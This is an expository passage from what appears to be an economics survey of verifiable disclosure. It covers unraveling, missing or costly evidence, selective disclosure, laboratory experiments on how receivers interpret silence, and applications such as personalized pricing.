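According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, the most widely used relaxation comes from a 1985 article by Dye. Suppose half of all sellers have a certificate that proves the exact quality of their item. The other half have no certificate and cannot prove that they lack one. Good and bad items are equally likely to have a certificate, and sellers can hide their certificates.

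Let y be the price of an item whose seller stays silent. Sellers with certificates show them if quality is above y and hide them if it is below. The silent sellers therefore form two groups:

- Half of all sellers have no certificate, and their items have an average quality of 1/2.
- A fraction y/2 of all sellers are hiding a certificate, and their items have an average quality of y/2.

The price must equal the average quality of all these items:

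y = (1/2 × 1/2 + y/2 × y/2) ÷ (1/2 + y/2).

This simplifies to y² + 2y = 1, so y = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

If every silent seller were hiding a certificate, unraveling would push this price down to 0. Here, the price stays above 0 because about 71% of silent sellers have no certificate to show. The buyer cannot tell them apart from the sellers who are hiding certificates, so both groups get the same price. Sellers without certificates get less than their items are worth on average, and sellers who are hiding certificates get more.

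The general equation expresses this balance. Let p be the probability that a seller has no evidence, μ the average quality and F(x) the share of items with quality below x. Then

p(μ − y) = (1 − p) ∫₀^y F(x) dx.

The left side is the total underpayment of sellers without evidence, and the right side is the total overpayment of sellers who hide their evidence. In the example, both equal about 0.043.

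Under the uniform distribution, the solution is the price y = √p/(1 + √p), which approaches zero slowly as p does. If only one seller in a hundred has no certificate, y is still about 0.09, so sellers with the worst 9% of items can withhold their certificates and pass as sellers who have none.

The equation always has exactly one solution. *Random Disclosure Costs* gives a short proof. If there were two equilibria, every silent seller would get more in the one with the higher silence price, and no other seller would get less. The average price would then be higher in that equilibrium, but it must equal average quality in both, so there cannot be two equilibria.

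The buyer is still as skeptical as the evidence allows. If no seller hid a certificate, silent sellers' items would be worth 0.5 on average. If sellers with quality below 0.2 hid theirs, the average would be about 0.433. No pattern of hiding can bring it below 0.414, because adding an item to the silent group lowers the average only if the item is worse than that average. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, credits this minimum property to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer.

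Bad news from another source can lead sellers to show certificates they had been hiding. If the buyer learns that an item's quality is below 0.5, the price a silent seller gets halves to about 0.207, so sellers who were hiding certificates for qualities between 0.207 and 0.414 now prefer to show them. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that investors can sometimes discover in this way that managers had been withholding information. If managers respond to bad news by proving that things are not as bad as investors feared, they probably had the proof before.

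### Proof that costs money

In models by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), every sender has evidence, but presenting it is costly. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the harm done when a competitor reads the disclosure.

Suppose proof costs 0.1, and let T be the lowest quality that sellers prove. Silent sellers then have qualities from 0 to T, so their items sell for T/2. A seller with quality T must be indifferent between proving it and staying silent:

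T − 0.1 = T/2, so T = 0.2.

Silent sellers therefore get 0.1. A seller with quality 0.19 would keep only 0.09 after paying for proof, so they stay silent too. For any cost c below 1/2, the cutoff is 2c. The best silent seller would gain half the width of the silent group by proving quality, so unraveling stops once the group is narrow enough that this gain no longer exceeds the cost. If proof costs 1/2 or more, nobody buys it.

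If proof costs 0.207, the cutoff is 0.414, the same as when half of all sellers have no certificate. But the two markets treat silent sellers very differently:

| | Half of sellers have no certificate | Proof costs 0.207 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sellers who stay silent | 71% | 41% |
| Price of a silent seller's item | 0.414 | 0.207 |
| Best quality that a seller with evidence conceals | 0.414 | 0.414 |
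| Who loses compared with free and complete proof | Sellers without a certificate, on average | Sellers who pay for proof, and the better silent ones |
| Average loss to all sellers | 0 | 0.121 |

When proof is costly, the buyer knows that every silent seller has chosen to be silent. The price of an item sold without proof stays above zero only because some of these sellers have items that are better than the worst but not good enough to justify the cost of proof.

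The last row of the table shows that missing evidence only moves money between sellers, whereas costly proof leaves them with less in total. Disclosure cannot raise the average price, which always equals average quality. If proof costs 0.1, 80% of sellers buy it and the average seller ends up with 0.42 instead of 0.5. Smith notes that a firm that does not yet know its own value would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing. Society may still benefit from disclosure, for example if competitors learn something useful.

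The scale of the market also affects the share of sellers who disclose when proof is costly, but not when certificates are missing. Suppose quality ranges from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. If proof still costs 0.1, the cutoff stays at 0.2, so only 2% of sellers stay silent instead of 20%. If the obstacle is instead missing certificates, the cutoff rises tenfold and 29% of sellers still disclose. Smith proves a similar result for normally distributed values: with missing evidence, neither the mean nor the variance affects the probability of disclosure. Greater average profitability therefore does not by itself explain why some firms disclose more than others.

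The harm from disclosure often depends on the news, so a fixed cost is a convenient simplification. A firm that reveals a better production method may discourage competitors, whereas a firm that reveals strong demand for a common product may attract new ones. In the second case the best news can do the most harm when disclosed, so the firm need not follow a simple cutoff. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer with equilibria in which the firm discloses only moderate values.

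#### One equation for both obstacles

*Random Disclosure Costs* treats the two obstacles as versions of a single model, in which each sender faces a disclosure cost that only the sender knows. If P is the price of silence, x the value and c the cost, then

P = E[x | x < P + c],

which means that the price of silence is the average value among senders who would gain less than their cost by disclosing. A cost that is the same for everyone gives Verrecchia's model, and a cost that is either zero or infinite gives Dye's.

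Akerlof's market for lemons fits too, although nobody in it presents evidence. An owner can keep an item and enjoy most of its value, or sell it at the price for items of unknown quality. Keeping the item corresponds to disclosure, because the owner's payoff then depends on the item's true quality. The cost of disclosure is the part of the value that the owner loses by not selling.

The obstacles can also occur together. Suppose half of all sellers have no certificate and the others must pay 0.1 to show theirs. The cost raises the cutoff from 0.414 to about 0.518, but the price a silent seller receives rises only from 0.414 to 0.418. The additional silent sellers have items only slightly better than the average silent seller's, so they barely raise the average.

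Full disclosure can return if senders can also waste money in public. Take the market where proof costs 0.1, and suppose a seller with quality 0.05 openly spends 0.05 on a worthless procedure. The buyer could take this to mean that quality is 0.05 and pay that much, which leaves the seller with nothing. The seller has no better option if the buyer treats silence as a sign of the worst quality. *Random Disclosure Costs* shows that a fully revealing equilibrium of this kind always exists. But in this market, no seller does better under full disclosure than in the equilibrium with a cutoff of 0.2, and sellers below the cutoff do worse, so it is hard to see why they would settle on it.

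### Room for only part of the evidence

Some senders have plenty of free evidence but can present only part of it. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) built on an example of Milgrom's to study a seller whose product has N attributes, each good or bad. The buyer values the product at its number of good attributes, and the seller has time to prove only one attribute.

Suppose there are three attributes, each independently good with probability 1/2. In the obvious equilibrium, a seller with at least one good attribute shows one of them at random. The buyer learns only that at least one attribute is good, which has probability 7/8, so the expected number of good attributes rises from 1.5 to 1.5 ÷ (7/8), or about 1.71.

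There is also a more informative equilibrium. Suppose the attributes have a known order, and the seller shows the first one that is good. The buyer then reasons as follows:

- If the seller shows that attribute 1 is good, nothing is known about the other two, so the expected number of good attributes is 2.
- If the seller shows attribute 2, attribute 1 must be bad, so the expected number is 1.5.
- If the seller shows attribute 3, the first two must be bad, so the number is 1.
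- If the seller shows no good attribute, all three must be bad.

The seller does best by showing the earliest good attribute, so the buyer's reasoning is correct. The buyer learns about attributes the seller never showed, because the choice of which to show is informative. The order can be arbitrary, but both players must know it.

We can measure how much the buyer learns by the average squared error of the estimate that remains:

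| | 3 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sees nothing | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| The seller shows a random good attribute | 0.43 | 2.48 |
| The seller shows the first good attribute | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| A rule makes the seller report attribute 1, good or bad | 0.50 | 2.25 |

With ten attributes, almost every seller has something good to show, so a good attribute chosen at random tells the buyer almost nothing. A rule that takes away the seller's choice then helps the buyer. But the same rule would hurt the buyer if sellers were already showing their first good attribute, because that choice also reveals that all the earlier attributes are bad, and the rule would reveal only one attribute.

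In all these cases, a seller with three good attributes cannot prove it. Such a seller gets at most 2, the same as one who has only the first good attribute and happens to need no other. Normality fails because a seller with two good attributes can prove either one, but not both in a single message. Unraveling then lacks its first step, in which the best sender distinguishes itself from all the others. When evidence may be missing or costly, the best sender can still take that step if evidence is available and its cost is low enough.

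#### Why selection differs from concealment

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of misleading a receiver with true evidence. A sender conceals evidence by showing less than the rules allow, and selects evidence by showing as much as the rules allow and choosing the most favorable items. In their model, which they also use for a laboratory experiment, the sender has N pieces of evidence and can show up to K of them. If K equals N, the sender can only conceal evidence.

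In their example, an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carry the letter A, compared with 10% in the yellow one. The sender sees the color and N balls drawn from the urn, putting each back before drawing the next, and always wants the receiver to think the urn is red. If there is room to show only one ball, a sender who has an A shows it:

| Balls drawn | Probability of a red urn if the sender shows an A | Probability of a red urn if the sender has no A to show |
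|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 38% |
| 10 | 60% | Less than 1% |
| 50 | 50% | Almost 0% |

The table shows two opposing effects. With more balls to choose from, a sender with a yellow urn can more easily find an A, so an A is weaker evidence. Farina and colleagues call this the imitation effect. But failing to find an A among ten balls is strong evidence of a yellow urn, which they call the revelation effect. If N keeps growing, the imitation effect outweighs the revelation effect, because nearly every sender can show the most favorable evidence.

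Before that point, more choice can help the receiver. When the sender can show three balls, the predicted correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's action is 0.70 if the sender has N = 3 balls, 0.85 if N = 10 and 0.24 if N = 50. For a fixed N, letting the sender show more balls always helps the receiver.

If a sender conceals evidence by showing fewer than K items, the receiver can treat the missing items as unfavorable, and a law can require the sender to show all K. Neither remedy works against a sender who selects which evidence to show, because that sender already shows K items. The receiver has to discount the evidence according to how many items the sender had to choose from. Farina and colleagues assume that the receiver knows this number, but a newspaper reader rarely knows how many stories the editor rejected.

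#### Asking for evidence, or asking an opponent

A receiver can sometimes get around the limit by choosing what to see. For example, the pianist can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. The listener can ask what she plays and then toss a coin to decide which kind to request. If the reward for playing both is $1 and the fine for failing is $10, someone who plays only classical music would lose $4.50 on average by claiming to play both. Someone who can play both is sure to get the reward. The pianist still plays only one piece, but her willingness to play either proves that she can play both. Glazer and Rubinstein introduced this use of random requests in 2004. The method requires the listener to be able to commit to the procedure and impose the fine.

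An opponent can also help establish the truth. Ben-Porath and colleagues adapt an example by Lipman and Seppi in which a judge must determine how much damage a defendant caused. For each wrong amount, the defendant's lawyer has a document that rules out only that amount, but the lawyer can show only one document. The plaintiff's lawyer names an amount first, and the judge accepts it unless the defendant's lawyer disproves it. If the defendant's lawyer does disprove it, the judge accepts the amount that the defendant's lawyer names.

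If the true damage is $40,000 and the plaintiff's lawyer claims $60,000, the other side can disprove the claim and then say there was no damage. The lawyer therefore claims exactly $40,000, which nobody can disprove. One document would prove little about the damage by itself, but the other side's threat to use it is enough to make the lawyer claim the true amount.

### Evidence gathered in private

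So far, the sender has obtained evidence by chance. A sender who chooses whether to look for evidence has an additional reason to look if they can hide bad results.

Suppose that in the earlier market, where the price equals expected quality, sellers at first know no more than the buyer, but each can secretly run a test that reveals and proves the item's quality. If nobody runs the test, silent sellers get 0.5. A seller who secretly ran it could show a result above 0.5 and hide any other, which would raise the seller's average price by 0.125. If the test costs less than that, sellers will run it. As more of them do so, the price silent sellers get falls and the test becomes more valuable, so in equilibrium all sellers run it and disclose the results.

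Sellers no longer have an excuse for silence, so the buyer learns everything. But the average price is still 0.5, so on average the sellers gain nothing from the tests they paid for. They would do better if the buyer could see whether they had run a test, because a seller could then refuse to run one, get 0.5 and save the cost.

*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for senders who must pay a fee to certify what they find. If the receiver can observe how the sender gathers evidence, there is an equilibrium in which the sender learns and certifies nothing. The receiver can therefore end up worse informed than if the sender gathered evidence unobserved.

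Disclosure rules also affect who takes a test. In a model of college admissions by Chade and Pram, which Ben-Porath and colleagues describe, students who expect to do badly on the entrance exam do not plan to take it, whether test-takers must reveal their scores or may withhold them. These students prefer mandatory disclosure, because when disclosure is optional, universities cannot distinguish them from students who took the exam and failed.

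The receiver may also want to choose who looks for evidence. Che and Kartik (2009) consider an adviser who has to work to find evidence, and whose initial opinion may differ from the receiver's. An adviser who disagrees expects the evidence to change the receiver's mind, so he works harder to find it, but he also hides unhelpful findings more often. If the probability of finding evidence were fixed, the receiver would prefer an adviser who agreed with her, but the extra effort can make a dissenting adviser more useful.

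#### Stopping the record at a good moment

Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who can privately run any number of experiments. To show one result, the sender must also show all earlier ones, but can hide any later ones.

In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise, and the dean initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. The dean gives a small raise if this probability reaches 40% and a big one if it reaches 80%. The small raise is worth 1 to the professor and the big one 6/5.

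If the dean could see every experiment, the professor would choose one that always gives a good result for good research and gives one 3/8 of the time for bad research. He would get a good result half the time, which would raise the dean's probability that the research is good to 40%. His expected payoff would therefore be 1/2.

This fails if he can keep experimenting in secret. After a good first result, he could run a second experiment that reveals whether the research is good. If it is, he would show both results and get the big raise. If not, he would show only the first and still expect the small raise. His average payoff after the first good result would rise from 1 to 0.4 × 6/5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.08. The dean can foresee this, so she no longer takes the first result at face value.

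The professor can remove the suspicion with a stricter experiment, in which bad research gives a good result only 1/16 of the time. A good result then raises the dean's probability to 80% and earns the big raise, so the professor has no reason to look further. The probability of a good result is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/16 = 1/4, which lowers his expected payoff to 0.3.

The prosecutor in the earlier example from Arieli and Stewart lost nothing by testing in private, because a result that secured a conviction left him nothing more to gain. Lou's professor does lose by testing in private, because the small raise still leaves him with more to gain. In Lou's model, the sender still reveals essentially everything he learns, as in the basic model, but the amount he chooses to learn changes.

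#### Dropping the early part of the record

Jiang's hedge fund manager can leave out the beginning of her trading record but not the end. Suppose each week's return is high or low, and investors who saw the whole record would care only about the number of high returns minus the number of low ones. It seems that the manager should start the record at the week that makes this difference greatest.

Under truth-leaning, some managers show more than that, including low returns at the beginning. Suppose every manager whose record looks bad from every starting date showed nothing. Some of them would be terrible performers, so investors would judge an empty record partly by them. A manager with only slightly more low returns than high ones would then do better to show the whole record. In equilibrium, enough managers do so that investors respond to their records and to an empty one in the same way.

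When two starting dates give the same difference, the manager chooses the earlier one. Every manager who can show the longer record can also show the shorter one, but not the other way round, so the longer record is more convincing.

No record is long enough to remove all suspicion, since there could always be an earlier run of losses.

### How much of the basic model survives

For a seller who always wants a higher price, the three obstacles undermine different parts of the unraveling argument:

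| With free and complete proof | Evidence may be missing | Proof is costly | Room for one attribute out of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best sender can prove it | Yes, if evidence is available | Yes, if the cost is low enough | No |
| Silence means the worst state | No | No | Yes |
| One message can prove all that the sender's evidence proves | Yes | Yes | No |
| The buyer always learns the state | No, but almost always if evidence is rarely missing | No, but almost always if proof is cheap enough | No, and more attributes can make this worse |

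When the buyer only decides whether to buy, the results depend on other features of the evidence, including how vague it can be. In the running example, this buyer requires an expected quality of at least 0.6, and the seller's best equilibrium payoff is 0.8. To achieve it, sellers must be able to say "at least 0.2" without revealing anything more. If they can only prove the exact quality or stay silent, the payoff falls to 0.4, even if every seller has free evidence. If silence led to a sale, every seller with quality below 0.6 would stay silent, and the average quality of silent sellers' items would be too low for the buyer.

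Suppose vague messages are available, but half of all sellers cannot prove anything. The best payoff is again 0.4, because only sellers with evidence can make a sale. If instead every seller can prove their quality, but any message other than silence costs 0.1, all sellers with quality of at least 0.2 will still pay it, since a sale earns them 1. The same items sell as when proof is free, and the seller's average payoff falls only from 0.8 to 0.72.

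## What laboratory and market evidence shows

The theory assumes that receivers know how to interpret silence. Economists can rarely observe what buyers in a market believe about a silent seller, or whether the seller had any proof to withhold. In a laboratory, they can give every sender free proof, pay participants according to their decisions, and record what receivers conclude from each message.

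### Silence in simple disclosure games

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports that senders in a simple sender-receiver game disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

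Receivers can make this mistake even if senders disclose just as the theory predicts. In the example with boxes of 10, 20 or 30 apples, suppose half the buyers naively pay the overall average of $22.50 for any silent seller's box, while the other half assume the worst and pay $10. A silent seller then gets $16.25 on average, so sellers with 20 or 30 apples disclose and only sellers with 10 stay silent. Data on disclosure alone would show full unraveling, even though every naive buyer who buys from a silent seller overpays by $12.50. If more than 80% of buyers were naive, sellers with 20 apples would stay silent too.

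Receivers can be naive about silence even when they are able to reason about it. Hagenbach and Saucet, in *Motivated Skepticism*, compared games about a neutral fact with games about something that mattered to the receivers' self-image. Compared with the neutral games, receivers were less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion was unflattering to them, and no more skeptical when it was flattering. The same person may therefore infer that a car is bad when the dealer doesn't disclose its quality, but not that they did badly on a test when the examiner doesn't disclose their score.

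Disclosure also depends on the sender's incentives. In *Communication with evidence in the lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) described each game by a graph that, like the masquerade relation, shows which states the sender would like to be taken for in each state. Senders disclosed everything when their interests agreed with the receiver's and sent vague messages otherwise. Senders did better, and receivers worse, when the graph had a cycle. This fits the theory, because a cycle can leave a skeptical receiver with no worst-case state to suspect. But Hagenbach and Perez-Richet explain most of the behavior without equilibrium, by supposing that players discard obviously bad strategies, then any that become obviously bad once those are gone, and so on.

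### When senders have more evidence than they can show

Farina and colleagues tested the selection model with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. As in their urn example, the sender saw the urn's color and N balls, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this probability was, and receivers earned more, on average, the more accurate it was. In the red urn, 45% of the balls had an A, 25% a B, 20% a C and 10% a D. In the yellow urn, 10% had an A, 20% a B, 25% a C and 45% a D.

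Each student took part in one of six treatments, which combined a K of 1 or 3 with an N of K, 10 or 50. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds, with a new partner drawn at random each round. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when the players had some experience.

| Balls the sender could show (K) | Balls the sender had (N) | Share of K that senders showed | Information sent, predicted | Information sent, observed | Information received | Receivers' guesses too high by |
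|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 points |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 points |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 points |

"Information received" is the correlation between the urn's color and the receivers' actual guesses. "Information sent" is the same correlation for the guesses of an ideal receiver, who uses Bayes' rule and knows how senders in that treatment behaved on average. The last column compares the actual guesses with the ideal ones, in percentage points.

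When senders could show every ball they had, they hid about a third of them. In the equilibrium that Farina and colleagues consider, senders can hide only balls with a D, so they would have shown at least 78% of the balls when they could show one and at least 73% when they could show three. When senders had 10 or 50 balls, they showed almost as many as they were allowed to and picked the most favorable ones.

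Farina and colleagues graded the messages, giving 4 points for an A and 1 for a D or a missing ball. When K was 1, the average grade rose from 2.31 with one ball to 3.63 with ten. Showing the best available evidence was the most common strategy. In the last 15 rounds, 56% of senders followed it at least 80% of the time, and 24% followed it every time.

#### Senders who avoid misleading the receiver

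The largest departure from the theory was in the treatments with 50 balls. When K was 1, the predicted correlation was 0.06, because almost every sender had an A to show, but the correlation based on senders' messages was 0.38.

A minority of senders account for much of this. They showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed their worst ones when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse because they seemed unwilling to mislead the receiver even with true evidence, the only kind they could send. When K was 3 and N was 50, 17% of senders belonged to this group. They earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for the 71% of senders who played close to equilibrium. With 10 balls, the group was smaller, at 9%, and its members gave up more, earning 32 points instead of 60.

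The data don't quite support the label. A sender who wanted the receiver to earn money would make the same choices, because a receiver facing a yellow urn earns more from a low guess.

These senders may help explain an old puzzle. Senders usually reveal more than the theory predicts in experiments on cheap talk, but less in experiments on verifiable disclosure. Farina and colleagues point out that most disclosure experiments use games in which the theory predicts full disclosure, so any departure from the prediction looks like withholding. In their own game, the sender can never prove the color of the urn, so senders can reveal either more or less than predicted.

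#### Receivers who are too optimistic

Receivers understood that evidence is weaker when the sender has more to choose from, but they did not lower their guesses enough. After seeing a single A when K was 1, they put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average if the sender had only that ball, and at 64% if the sender had 50 balls. In equilibrium, the 64% would be about 50%. The best response to the actual senders was somewhat higher than 50%, because some of them did not show an A when the urn was yellow, but it was still below 64%.

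Receivers misjudged hidden evidence and selected evidence by similar amounts. When senders could have shown all their balls but showed none, guesses were too high by 10 points if K was 1 and by 15 if K was 3. When senders had more balls than they could show and showed as many as they could, guesses were too high by 5 to 12 points. Receivers did better when senders showed every ball, which involved no selection. Their guesses were then on average 5 points too high with one ball and about 3 points too low with three.

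Selection still did more harm overall because receivers encountered it in almost every round when N was 10 or 50. They saw an empty message only about a third of the time when N was 1, and less often when N was 3.

Farina and colleagues show that all these patterns can arise if some receivers take evidence at face value and draw no conclusion from silence. After an A, this kind of naive receiver always answers 82%, however many balls the sender had. If 44% of receivers did this and the rest answered 50%, the average guess with 50 balls would be 64%, as in the experiment. The share of naive receivers could be lower if the others answered above 50% because they expected some senders to be averse to deception.

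Caution alone does not explain why the average guess in the experiment was too high in every treatment. Receivers did respond less to differences between messages than an ideal receiver would, as they would if they were cautious and kept their guesses too close to 50%. But caution would make guesses too low after good news as well as too high after bad news, and these errors would roughly cancel out, since half of the urns are red.

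After every round, participants saw the color of the urn and all the balls that the sender could have shown, which is more complete feedback than real buyers usually get. Receivers in many treatments became more skeptical over time, but they were still too optimistic in the last 15 rounds.

### Varying verifiability and commitment together

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment with 384 participants from New York University in which some senders could lie and others could not. One ball was drawn at random from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's color correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

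The sender first announced a plan that gave the probability of each message for each color. After learning the color, the sender could secretly revise the plan. The message came from the announced plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, which measures the sender's commitment. At 100% there was no revision. In half of the treatments the sender could name either color or say nothing, and in the other half could name only the true color or say nothing.

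Theory predicts that, without commitment, senders who cannot lie reveal everything and senders who can lie are not believed. Commitment therefore makes the first group less informative and the second more informative. With full commitment, the predicted correlation between the color and the guess is 0.5 under both rules.

Participants reacted to commitment in the predicted directions. The table covers the treatments in which the announced plan determined the message with 80% probability. For each stage, it shows the correlation that an ideal receiver would achieve if all messages came from that stage. The predictions follow from the equilibrium strategies that Fréchette and colleagues report.

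| | Announced plan, predicted | Announced plan, observed | Secret revision, predicted | Secret revision, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender cannot lie | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Sender can lie | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.02 |

The revisions matched the theory almost exactly, but the announced plans revealed too much when the sender could not lie and too little when the sender could. With full commitment, verifiable messages also conveyed more information than unverifiable ones, although the theory predicts no difference.

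Fréchette and colleagues attribute the gap to "commitment blindness": some senders plan as if they could not commit. If they cannot lie, they plan to prove every red ball, so their silence reveals every blue one, whereas if they can lie, they plan to say "red" every time, which tells the receiver nothing. Aversion to lying cannot explain the gap, because it would make unverifiable messages more informative. A rule that prevents lies may therefore help receivers more in practice than in theory.

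Receivers also responded to the wording of messages, which in theory should not matter once they know the sender's plan. In a 2019 draft, Fréchette and colleagues describe a version with full commitment, two messages and 70 participants. When a message made a red ball at least as likely as a blue one, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% of the time if it was "blue".

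### Evidence from markets

The 2019 draft also summarizes two early field studies. Mathios (2000) studied a law that required nutrition labels on salad dressings. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels, but a range of high-fat dressings did not. After the law took effect, sales of the highest-fat dressings fell. Jin and Leslie (2003) studied a requirement that restaurants display hygiene grade cards. Hygiene scores rose, demand became more responsive to hygiene, and fewer people went to the hospital with food-borne illnesses.

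Later work has looked at financial markets. Farina and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic as evidence that managers withhold information. They also cite Koehler and Mercer's 2009 finding that mutual fund companies selectively advertise their better-performing funds, though this is not concealment.

These studies show that unraveling is incomplete in practice, but they don't show that buyers are naive. Sellers may stay silent even when buyers are rational, because proof is costly, because some sellers have no proof, or because buyers don't respond to small differences in quality. Salad dressing makers can easily have the fat content measured, so a lack of proof probably doesn't explain their silence, but either of the other two reasons could.

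The fall in sales of the highest-fat dressings also does not establish whether buyers were naive, because mandatory disclosure can hurt the worst products even when buyers are rational. In the earlier market with rational buyers and a proof cost of 0.1, sellers with qualities from 0 to 0.2 stay silent and all receive a price of 0.1. If a law makes them prove their quality, the worst seller's price falls to 0 and the best silent seller's price rises to 0.2.

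A better test is whether the average price of the silent products changes when a law reveals their qualities. In this example, it stays at 0.1. Suppose instead that proof is free but naive buyers pay 0.5 for any silent seller's item. Sellers with quality below 0.5 then stay silent, and the law lowers their average price from 0.5 to 0.25.

Even this test can fail when buyers only decide whether to buy at a fixed price. In the seller's best equilibrium of the running example, compulsory disclosure would cut sales from 80% of items to 40%, even though the buyer has correct beliefs about the average quality of what sellers offer. To show that buyers are naive, economists need evidence of what buyers believe about silent sellers. Experiments provide this evidence directly, but their participants are students playing an artificial game.

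### What the results imply for mandatory disclosure

Naive receivers are a reason for mandatory disclosure that the classical theorem leaves out. In the last example with naive buyers, buyers overpay silent sellers by 0.25 on average, and a mandate would end this. If sellers are instead silent because proof costs 0.1, a mandate would make the silent 20% pay for it, which averages 0.02 across all sellers. Buyers would gain nothing, because the price already equals the average value of silent sellers' items.

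When evidence is noisy, a disclosure mandate can reduce the information receivers get. Some deception-averse senders in the urn experiment hid a favorable ball because they knew the urn was yellow, so their silence was informative. Requiring senders to show every ball would lower the correlation an ideal receiver could achieve by about 0.02 with one ball and 0.04 with three.

Actual receivers might still benefit, because they respond better to evidence that involves no choice. Farina and colleagues simulated a mandate for the treatment with one ball. Without the mandate, the simulated correlation between the color and the guess was 0.32. With it, the correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers responded to each message as before, and rose to 0.34 if their average response to each message became correct. The gain is small, but one ball never gives much information about an urn. A mandate could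 achieve more where the evidence proves the state exactly, as in the naive buyers' market.

Requiring senders to fill the available space would have changed little with 10 or 50 balls, because they already filled nearly all of it. A regulator could instead specify which items senders must show, as when an employer asks about particular past jobs. It is uncertain whether this would make messages more informative, because when senders had room to show three balls, their messages conveyed more if they had 10 balls to choose from than if they had only three.

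Letting the receiver rather than the sender choose what to check may not help the receiver much. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) ran an experiment in which the sender made a statement about two things, at most one of which could be verified. Evidence helped receivers, but their payoffs did not depend significantly on whether they or the sender chose what to verify.

Another option is to require more evidence, such as two letters of recommendation instead of one. With 10 balls, raising K from 1 to 3 increased receivers' information from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, it fell from 0.23 to 0.15, although this difference is not statistically significant. Farina and colleagues conclude that a higher K always benefits the receiver, but their 50-ball data are less clear. If receivers have too little time to read more, a regulator can require a summary, like American nutrition labels. A summary loses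 some detail, and somebody has to verify it.

A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers interpret silence. For example, a website that lists restaurants could write "this restaurant chose not to display its grade" instead of leaving a blank. This would cost less than a mandate, but it would not help customers who prefer not to conclude that the grade is poor.

Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that report cards for heart surgery led hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which was the worry raised earlier. Sicker patients also had worse outcomes overall.

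## Where economic theory uses the model

In most examples so far, the sender wants to look as good as possible. Economists also use the model for senders who would lose by revealing the exact truth, for senders who choose a project before they disclose its result, and for several senders who address the same receiver.

| Use | Sender | State | What the sender can prove | Receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
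| Personalized prices | A buyer | What the good is worth to the buyer | A range or set that contains this value | The price |
| Insurance | A customer | The customer's risk of a loss | A set of possible risks | Which contracts to offer |
| Product information | A firm | The product's attributes | Any true statement about them | Whether to buy |
| Stock prices | A manager | Which projects have succeeded | A project's result, once evidence arrives | The share price |
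| Lawsuits | Two opposing lawyers | The damage done | That certain amounts are wrong | The award |
| Filling a post | Several departments | What the post is worth in each | A department's own value, if it has evidence | Which department gets the post |

### A buyer who proves what a good is worth

Suppose a monopolist sells one item, which costs nothing to supply, to a buyer whose value for it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At a price of p the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p, so expected profit is p(1 − p). This is highest at a price of 1/2, which gives the seller 1/4 and the buyer an average surplus of 1/8. The item is worth 1/2 to the buyer on average, and the remaining 1/8 is lost because the buyer does not buy when their value is below 1/2.

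Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, let the buyer prove something about the buyer's value for the product before the seller sets the price. They have in mind online shoppers who control their own data.

If the buyer can only prove the exact value or stay silent, no buyer is better off than without disclosure. A buyer who proves the value has to pay all of it, so every buyer whose value is above s, the price for silence, stays silent. The seller earns s(1 − s) from these buyers. If s were below 1/2, the seller could earn more by charging silent buyers 1/2, so the price for silence is never lower than the price without disclosure.

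Buyers can do better if they can prove that their value lies in a range. In one equilibrium, each buyer proves which of the ranges 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on contains their value. If the seller learns that the value lies between a and 2a, a price p in that range earns p(2a − p)/a on average, which falls as p rises above a. The seller therefore charges a, and every buyer buys.

The range from a to 2a contains a fraction a of all buyers, who pay a and keep a surplus of a/2 on average. Adding up the ranges gives:

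- profit: 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3
- buyer's surplus: 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6

Both sides do better than they would without disclosure. Buyers with values above 1/2 still pay 1/2, and almost all the others now get the item for less than it is worth to them.

A skeptical seller assumes the highest value that an unexpected message allows. A buyer with a value of 0.6 who says "between 0.3 and 0.7" faces a price of 0.7 and buys nothing. Unraveling does not start, because the buyer with the lowest value in a range already pays that value and would pay the same after proving it.

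The arrangement also survives if some buyers have no proof. The seller charges silent buyers 1/2, and the others gain nothing by imitating them.

### How the buyer and seller divide the gains

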